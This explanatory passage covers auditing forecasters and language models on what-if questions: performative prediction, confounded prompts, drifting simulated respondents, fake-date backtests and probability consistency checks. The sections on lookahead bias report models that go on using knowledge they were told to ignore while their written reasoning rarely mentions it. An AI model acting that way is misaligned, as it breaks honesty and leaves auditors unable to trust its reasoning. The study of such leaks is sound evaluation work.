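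A forecaster's skill is the percentage by which its error is lower than that of a forecast that repeats the last value. Across the forecasters, skill ranged from 48 to 85 percent on repeated values and from −7 to 50 percent on new ones. The table includes XGBoost, a standard method based on decision trees, and two general-purpose language models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received the numbers as text.

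| Forecaster | Skill on repeated values | Skill on new values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84% | 43% |
| TS-ICL | 80% | 24% |
| XGBoost | 65% | 7% |
| Linear regression | 49% | −7% |

Forecasting from new input values is much harder when several inputs change together. The language models Claude and Gemini both had a skill of 75 percent when one input changed. When five changed, Claude's skill was 19 percent and Gemini's was 15 percent, while a foundation model called t0-gamma did best with 27 percent. The number of changed inputs made little difference when their values had occurred before. A planner who has tested her forecaster only on price changes therefore has little evidence of how well it will forecast when the price, the temperature and the number of customers all change together.

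Skill on new values improved with more past events. Claude's rose from 24 percent with the fewest events in the history to 58 percent with the most, and Chronos-2's rose from 6 to 35 percent. Even with the most events, skill on new values remained well below skill on repeated values.

Events in the history multiply an input by at most 8, while a new event can multiply it by up to 20. In one of the road-traffic relationships, the added delay is proportional to $e^{1.1(f-1)} - 1$, where $f$ is the multiplier. Raising $f$ from 8 to 15 makes the added delay about 2,200 times as large, which would not happen on a real road. Ashok and colleagues state that they are testing whether a model learns a relationship from its history, not whether the relationship is physically realistic. The scores are therefore a warning about extrapolation, but a poor estimate of the error to expect from a 10 percent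 price rise slightly outside the usual range.

WhatIf-Bench also omits the audit's other difficulties. Ashok and colleagues set the effect of each input and keep it fixed, and every input affects the outcome. The benchmark has no confounding, so a forecaster that would answer 0 in the original electricity market could still score well. Nobody in the simulations anticipates an event or changes behaviour in response to a new rule. A high score on new values would show that a forecaster can extend a stable relationship, which is necessary for many what-if questions but not enough for questions about a new tariff.

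### When the forecast changes the outcome

So far, the forecasts have had no effect on the market. Suppose the planner now publishes a forecast of tomorrow's wholesale electricity price. The usual price is 80 euros, and a power-station outage would raise it to 100 if nobody published a forecast. Traders respond to a high forecast by arranging extra supply, which lowers the price by 0.50 euros for every euro the forecast is above 80. If she publishes a forecast of 100, the price is 90.

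Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative. They treat putting a model into use as an intervention that sets its parameters $\theta$. The data that result have a distribution $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which depends on the model. The model's average error in use is its performative risk,

$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),$$

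where $Z$ is an observation drawn from that distribution and $\ell$ is the penalty for an error. A test on old records uses data produced under a different model, or none, so it can give a different answer.

Companies usually respond to such errors by retraining. If the planner retrains after each outage of this kind, each new forecast is the price that followed the previous forecast. Her forecasts run 100, 90, 95 and 92.50, and approach 93.33. Publishing a forecast of 93.33 would make it come true. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They prove that retraining converges to such a model if the data change little enough when the model changes and the penalty for errors meets certain mathematical conditions.

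If the price reacts more strongly to the forecast, retraining can push the forecasts further from the stable value. For example, if each euro of the forecast above 80 lowered the price by 1.50 euros, the stable value would be 88, but the forecasts would run 100, 70, 115 and 47.50. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what governs retraining when a model has a strong influence. Hardt explains stable points by starting from a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, such as the intrinsic quality of an item.

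The forecast with the lowest error may not be the one closest to the true probability. In an example based on Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin, a forecaster publishes a probability of $0.5 + \theta$ that an event will happen, and the true probability is then $0.7 + 0.2\theta$. A forecast of 75 percent is stable because the event then happens 75 percent of the time. But publishing 83 percent gives the lowest expected squared error, although the event then happens only 77 percent of the time. The exaggerated forecast is further from the true probability, but it makes the outcome easier to predict. (In the full example, the forecaster exaggerates in the opposite direction just as often.) An auditor who looked only at errors after publication would prefer the forecaster that exaggerates.

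Publication also changes the reference effect. In the earlier example, traders lower the price by 0.50 euros for each euro above 80. The forecaster's response here is the amount by which an outage raises its price forecast.

| Forecaster's response to the outage | True effect if the forecast stays private | True effect if the planner publishes it |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 13.33 | 20 | 13.33 |
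| 10 | 20 | 15 |

The correct forecast is 20 if it is kept private and 13.33 if it is published. An auditor who took the reference effect from a simulator without traders would pass the forecaster that answers 20 and fail the one that answers 13.33, regardless of whether the planner intended to publish the forecasts. The audit therefore has to treat publication as a separate intervention. In the causal graph, the published forecast becomes a variable with an arrow to the price, and the auditor must state whether the forecast is published and which forecaster produced it.

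Old records can mislead for the same reason. Suppose the planner published forecasts from a program that predicted outages would raise the price by 20, and her records from that period show that they raised it by 10. A new forecaster trained on those records predicts 10, and an auditor who estimates the reference effect from the same records approves it. Once the planner publishes the new forecasts, traders arrange less extra supply than they did under the old ones, and outages raise the price by 15.

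To measure the traders' reaction, she could publish the forecast on randomly chosen days and compare prices after similar outages. The result would hold only while traders kept reacting the same way. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model again always produces the same distribution of data. A later review, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes research since then on effects that change over time and on predictions that lose people's trust by being wrong. If traders stopped believing the planner's forecasts, an outage would again raise the price by 20, and she would have to remeasure the reference effect.

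## Do the methods carry over to language models that forecast from text?

The planner could also describe her market to a language model in a paragraph, add the week's news and ask how much electricity her customers will use. On WhatIf-Bench, language models read tables of numbers written out as text, so the inputs were still a fixed list, which a paragraph doesn't provide. When she changes the price column for Chronos-2, the temperature column stays the same. If her prompt to a language model doesn't mention the weather, the model can infer it, and may infer different weather when she changes the price.

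An auditor can still run the model twice and subtract one forecast from the other, but it is harder to say what she changed. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that a one-word edit specifies exactly how the text changed, but not how its meaning changed. "The company raises its price" and "the company hikes its price" describe the same event, yet the second may suggest angry customers. The paper lists three ways to deal with this: specifying the wording narrowly enough that all the versions still allowed have the same effect, trying many wordings and checking that the effect is stable, or justifying an average over them.

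### Two prompts for one price

The phrase "if the price is 10 percent higher" could mean that a higher price was observed or that someone set it. Rewording the phrase doesn't resolve this unless the planner says where the price came from.

| | Cause left open | Cause stated |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Next week's electricity price is 10 percent above its usual level. How much will customers use? | The company drew lots to choose next week's price. The draw put it 10 percent above its usual level. How much will customers use? |
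| What should stay the same as at the usual price | The recorded history | The recorded history, the weather, the cost of fuel and anything else the draw could not affect |
| What may change | Anything that tends to accompany a high price | Only what the price itself changes |
| Correct change in consumption per unit of price, in the original electricity market | 0 | −0.5 |

Each prompt needs its own comparison run with the price at its usual level. The comparison run for the lottery prompt should also mention the lottery, or the model response will include any effect of mentioning it. The planner should also say how long the price will last and whether customers know, since the last section showed that both can change the effect.

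The phrase "if rates are cut" is ambiguous in the same way, as the two forecasts of US inflation at zero interest rates showed. To ask about the policy itself, the auditor can state that the central bank cut rates for reasons unrelated to the economy.

### Simulated shoppers who read the price tag

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, argue that improving the model cannot solve this problem. If one prompt fits two questions with different correct answers, any single answer is wrong for at least one of them.

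In a 2025 revision of the paper, the researchers told GPT-4o-mini that it was a customer looking at one of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the regular price. They then asked it for details that should stay the same when an experiment changes only the price. At higher prices, it reported a higher price at the last purchase, a more expensive competing product and more days until the expiry date. These are sensible guesses about a real shop, where prices move together, but they mean that the simulated shopper faces a different situation at every price.

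Gui and Toubia put similar purchase questions to 991 people. Human demand fell as the price rose, while simulated demand first rose and then fell. The details the model invented could explain part of the rise, because a shopper who takes a low price as a sign of an old product has a reason not to buy it.

Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Intervention*, describe the same fault in the notation of causal inference. Let $a$ be the treatment, $x$ the unstated attributes of a simulated person and $Y$ the response. A randomized experiment measures

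$$\sum_x E[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x),$$

while the language model produces

$$\sum_x E[Y \mid a, x]\,P(x \mid a).$$

When a language model simulates a participant in an experiment, it makes up the person from the whole prompt, including the treatment, so changing the treatment can also change who the person is. This can't happen with a real participant, who exists before the experiment starts. Lin and colleagues therefore compare these simulations to observational studies, even though the researcher assigns the treatments.

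Lin and colleagues test for this drift with negative control outcomes, which are questions whose answers the treatment could not have changed. For example, the planner could ask her language model whether yesterday was hot. If the answer is yes in 50 percent of runs at the usual price and 70 percent at the higher one, changing today's price has also changed the model's answers about yesterday's weather. To measure the drift, Lin and colleagues take the absolute difference in each answer's share between the two prices, add these up and halve the total, which gives 0.2 here. The correct value is 0, though a small sample will rarely give exactly that.

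In the experiments, simulated people read a leading statement before a survey question, or discussed a book or film with an AI agent that praised or criticized it. Most of the models drifted, meaning that the simulated people's answers about things like race and political party depended on which statement they had read or which agent they had talked to. Some of the drift in the survey may be legitimate, because some control questions were about other political opinions, which a leading statement could also sway in real people.

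### Do the remedies work?

Filling in the missing details does not necessarily solve the problem. Gui and Toubia found that adding demographic details improved the demand curve but did not correct it. When they also stated a fixed price for a competing drink, simulated shoppers always bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never if it cost more. Mentioning the competitor had made it too important. In another test, the error first fell and then rose as they expanded the description from 14 to 30 characteristics.

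Lin and colleagues asked the simulated person for more attributes, then fixed the same answers under both treatments. In the survey, adding region, income, education and marital status initially increased the drift for several models, while questions close to the survey's topic reduced it. The method often worked in the conversations too, but did little for GPT-OSS-20B. The estimated effects changed in early rounds and then settled, but the study has no human experiment to compare them with, so we don't know whether the final values are right.

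The planner can't check for drift just by asking the model. *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026) reports that changing only a simulated person's attitude to risk can change the phone-case colour they choose, and that such drift can remain even when the model's description of itself passes a check.

Gui and Toubia's preferred remedy is to describe the experiment in the prompt, including the range from which the price is randomly drawn. This reduced the error in predicted purchase rates by 1 percent to more than 60 percent for every model they tried, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1. The table shows the average error for GPT-4o-mini, with and without further training. The trained versions were tested on product categories left out of that training.

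| Further training | Randomization not mentioned | Randomization stated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.532 | 0.397 |
| Human survey answers | 0.134 | 0.113 |
| Survey answers and Amazon purchase records | 0.233 | 0.120 |

Always answering 50 percent gives an error of at most 0.5. The untrained model did worse than that with the original prompt and only somewhat better with the new one. Training on experimental data helped far more. The statement about randomization helped most when the training data also included purchase records from outside the experiment, which contained no cases of people deciding not to buy. The first row may overstate the benefit of mentioning randomization, because the new prompt also cast the model as an expert predicting a customer's answer instead of as the customer.

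Those models are old by now. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, gave seven recent ones, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, a fully specified version of the problem. In one example, a laboratory charged 500 batteries slowly or quickly, and technicians mostly used slow charging for batteries from a newer production line. The prompt states that the production line is the only confounder and gives all the counts. Among batteries that were charged slowly, 59.8 percent kept most of their capacity. If the laboratory charged every battery slowly, the figure would be

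$$0.442 \times 0.204 + 0.558 \times 0.781 = 0.526,$$

where 0.442 and 0.558 are the shares from the older and newer lines.

The models got nearly all such questions right. DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM 5.3 each made one error, on the same set of batteries, giving exactly the observational rate. Ten answers per model are too few to show how rare such errors are. The results suggest that current models can distinguish observing a value from setting it when the prompt spells out the difference. The planner's prompt will rarely do so, because she may not know the confounders.

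### A forecaster that has read the ending

Language models also memorize past outcomes from their training data. Suppose the planner asks about a week three years ago, when consumption was 100 units and a higher price would have reduced it to 97. A model that has not memorized the actual figure might forecast 102 at the actual price and 99 at the higher one. Both forecasts are 2 too high, so the errors cancel and the model response of −3 is correct. If the model has memorized the figure, it forecasts 100 and 99, and the response shrinks to −1 because memorization corrects only the first forecast.

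A strict counterfactual starts from the actual episode, so a language model can be allowed to know what happened. But the planner can't control which facts the model uses, or whether it uses them in both runs. Some questions also have published answers. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) gives models a policy, a country and a year, and asks what would have happened without the policy. A model could answer correctly by recalling an economist's evaluation.

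Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date doesn't work well. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 477 questions from forecasting competitions and told them to use only knowledge from before January 2023. They scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). The models did much better on questions whose answers were already public when their training data ended, and the instruction closed 48 percent of that gap.

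Li and colleagues have a good test of whether the older questions were simply easier. Questions resolved in late 2024 fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 on them and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that were new to both models, GPT-5.1 was slightly ahead.

Reading a model's reasoning does not reliably catch the leak. When asked to reason step by step, models trained for reasoning had a larger gap than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067), although 98.8 percent of their written reasoning did not mention later events. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) instead estimates how much a model has memorized about a given company and date. Higher estimates went with apparently stronger forecasts of company investment before the model's training cutoff, but not after it.

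### Moving the calendar to 2030

Economists usually judge a forecasting model with a backtest, in which they pretend to be at a past date, forecast from there and compare the forecast with what happened. They can re-estimate a VAR using only data up to that date, but retraining a large language model for every date would be far too expensive. *Fake Date Tests* (Eliseev and Seleznev, 2026) proposes a check that takes little compute to see whether a language model's backtest is informative.

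One of their prompts gives the date as May 15, 2005, with a US policy rate of 3.0 percent, output growth of 3.6 percent over the year and inflation of 3.5 percent. The model must forecast the policy rate a year ahead without using any knowledge from after May 2002 except these figures. A second prompt has the same figures and restriction but gives the date as February 15, 2030. A model that obeys the restriction can't use any other specific knowledge about either date, so its two forecasts should be the same.

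This audit takes two runs, and its reference effect is known in advance to be zero. It assumes only that the date itself should not matter, and it needs no simulator, experiment or causal graph.

Eliseev and Seleznev tested Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025, drawing 100 forecasts for each prompt. All three models failed the test for interest rates, inflation and output growth. The differences between forecasts under the real and false dates were largest around the financial crisis and the pandemic. Given the figures for November 2008, every model forecast lower values under the real date, mostly because it associated that date with the start of a recession. Given the figures for May 2021, the models forecast faster growth under the real date because they associated it with the recovery from the pandemic.

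In a second version of the test, the ban starts on the forecast date, as it would in an ordinary backtest. The models failed this version too. They may have used knowledge of later events, or they may just have known more about the economy of the time than the three figures showed. The second kind of knowledge is legitimate, but it still makes a backtest misleading, because a model has much less of it about the months after its release. In at least one case, a model clearly used knowledge of later events. When asked to forecast inflation a year ahead from August 2008, Qwen3 cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009.

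The date itself could change a forecast, for example if a model associates 2030 with higher interest rates. To check, Eliseev and Seleznev moved the ban to August 2025, close to the models' release, and tried forecast dates up to 2035. The forecasts usually varied much less than they had between the real and false dates. Exceptions included a seasonal pattern in some of Qwen3's growth forecasts, but the main differences remained when they compared matching months.

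These results cast serious doubt on backtests of the three models with prompts like these. Newer models might do better, and the test is easy enough to repeat for each model and prompt. A model that passes could still be using memorized events, because they could affect the forecasts for both dates equally. Forecasting only events after a model's release is safer but slow, since only twelve monthly inflation figures come out each year.

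### Worlds that nobody has written about

A new simulated world avoids the memory problem and also provides a reference effect. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) gave 24 language models written reports on simulated games and epidemics. They found the true probabilities by running each world forward about a thousand times from the point where the report stopped.

Language models estimated the probability of an event in a strategy game, then estimated it again after being told a fact about the game's future. This tests how they respond to observing a fact, rather than to an intervention that makes it true. When the fact should have changed the answer by more than five percentage points, the models moved in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time. But they so often moved by the wrong amount that, on average, the new forecasts were no more accurate than the old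 ones. None of the 24 models beat a simple rule that ignored the fact and used the event's frequency in other games.

In the epidemics test setting, one added sentence states that a quarter, half or 90 percent of the population receives a vaccine on day 21, and the model forecasts later infections. The 23 models that answered every question all did better than a baseline that ignored the vaccine. However, the score measures how accurately the models forecast infections, not how accurately they estimate the vaccine's effect. To measure the latter, an auditor would need to score the difference between the forecasts with and without vaccination.

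### Do the probabilities fit together?

The planner can find some errors in a language model's forecasts by checking its probabilities against each other, without a causal graph and before the outcome is known. Suppose the model gives a 50 percent chance of a high price tomorrow, a 60 percent chance of high consumption if the price is high, and a 20 percent chance of both. The first two numbers imply a 30 percent chance of both, so at least one of the three is wrong.

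Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, test ten rules of this kind. Besides the rule for conditional and joint probabilities, they check that an event and its opposite add up to 1, and that

$$P(B) = P(B \mid A)P(A) + P(B \mid \text{not } A)P(\text{not } A).$$

They ask each question separately, so the model can't adjust one answer to fit another. One of their scores is the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent forecasts, whatever happens. For an event with forecast $p$ and its opposite with forecast $q$, it is

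$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)} + \sqrt{(1-p)q}\right).$$

Two forecasts that should add up to 1 score 0.010 if they are 0.5 and 0.6, but 0.057 if they are 0.89 and 0.01. Both sums are off by 0.1, but the score penalizes errors more heavily when a forecast is close to 0 or 1. A second score measures how far the forecasts are from those of an ideal forecaster who counts outcomes in a limited number of simulations.

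Among forecasters built on 2024 models, violations of the conditional rule correlated strongly with poor accuracy, as measured by the Brier score. The correlation was 0.92 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 for questions based on news. For the rule about opposites, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so that check is a poor guide to accuracy. General ability may explain part of the connection, since better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

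Forcing a model to be consistent is much less useful. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted forecasts to satisfy one rule, neither accuracy nor consistency with other rules reliably improved. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) moved forecasts from GPT-5.1 with web search to the nearest consistent set, which removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.8 percent. They also trained a smaller model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind each. This improved the score by 9.3 percent and removed 82 to 90 percent of the inconsistency. Without the reasoning, the improvement was 2.7 percent, so most of the gain seems to come from the evidence in the reasoning.

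The best current models are fairly consistent. Potash compared models' direct answers with the answers implied by their other probabilities, and the average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had larger inconsistencies, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions. In every model, inconsistent answers tended to be less accurate, so a large difference is a useful warning that an answer may be wrong, even when the correct answer is unknown.

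### Consistent and still wrong

A small gap is not evidence that a model has the right causal effect. Suppose half of all days are hot. The price is high on 80 percent of hot days and 20 percent of mild days. The chance of high consumption is as follows.

| | Normal price | High price |
|---|---|---|
| Mild day | 40% | 10% |
| Hot day | 90% | 60% |

A high price lowers the chance of high consumption by 30 points in any weather. But high prices mostly occur on hot days, so consumption in the records is high on half of the days at either price. A language model that has learned these records gives 50 percent for a high price, 50 percent for high consumption at either price and 25 percent for both together. These probabilities are all correct and consistent with one another. If the planner then asks what would happen if she set a high price, the correct answer is 35 percent. But if the model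 answers 50 percent again, it violates none of the ten rules.

One check connects the two kinds of question without a graph. Setting the price high changes nothing on the days when it would have been high anyway. Those days are half of the total and contribute 25 percentage points to the answer, while the other half can add anything from 0 to 50. The answer must therefore lie between 25 and 75 percent. This check catches some absurd forecasts but allows both 35 and 50 percent.

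A stricter check, which Potash used for the batteries, is to ask the model about hot and mild days separately. If its answers match the table, they imply $0.5 \times 60 + 0.5 \times 10 = 35$ percent, which contradicts its original answer of 50. But the planner has to know that the weather is the confounder. If she asked about air-conditioner use instead, she could fault a model whose original answer was right.
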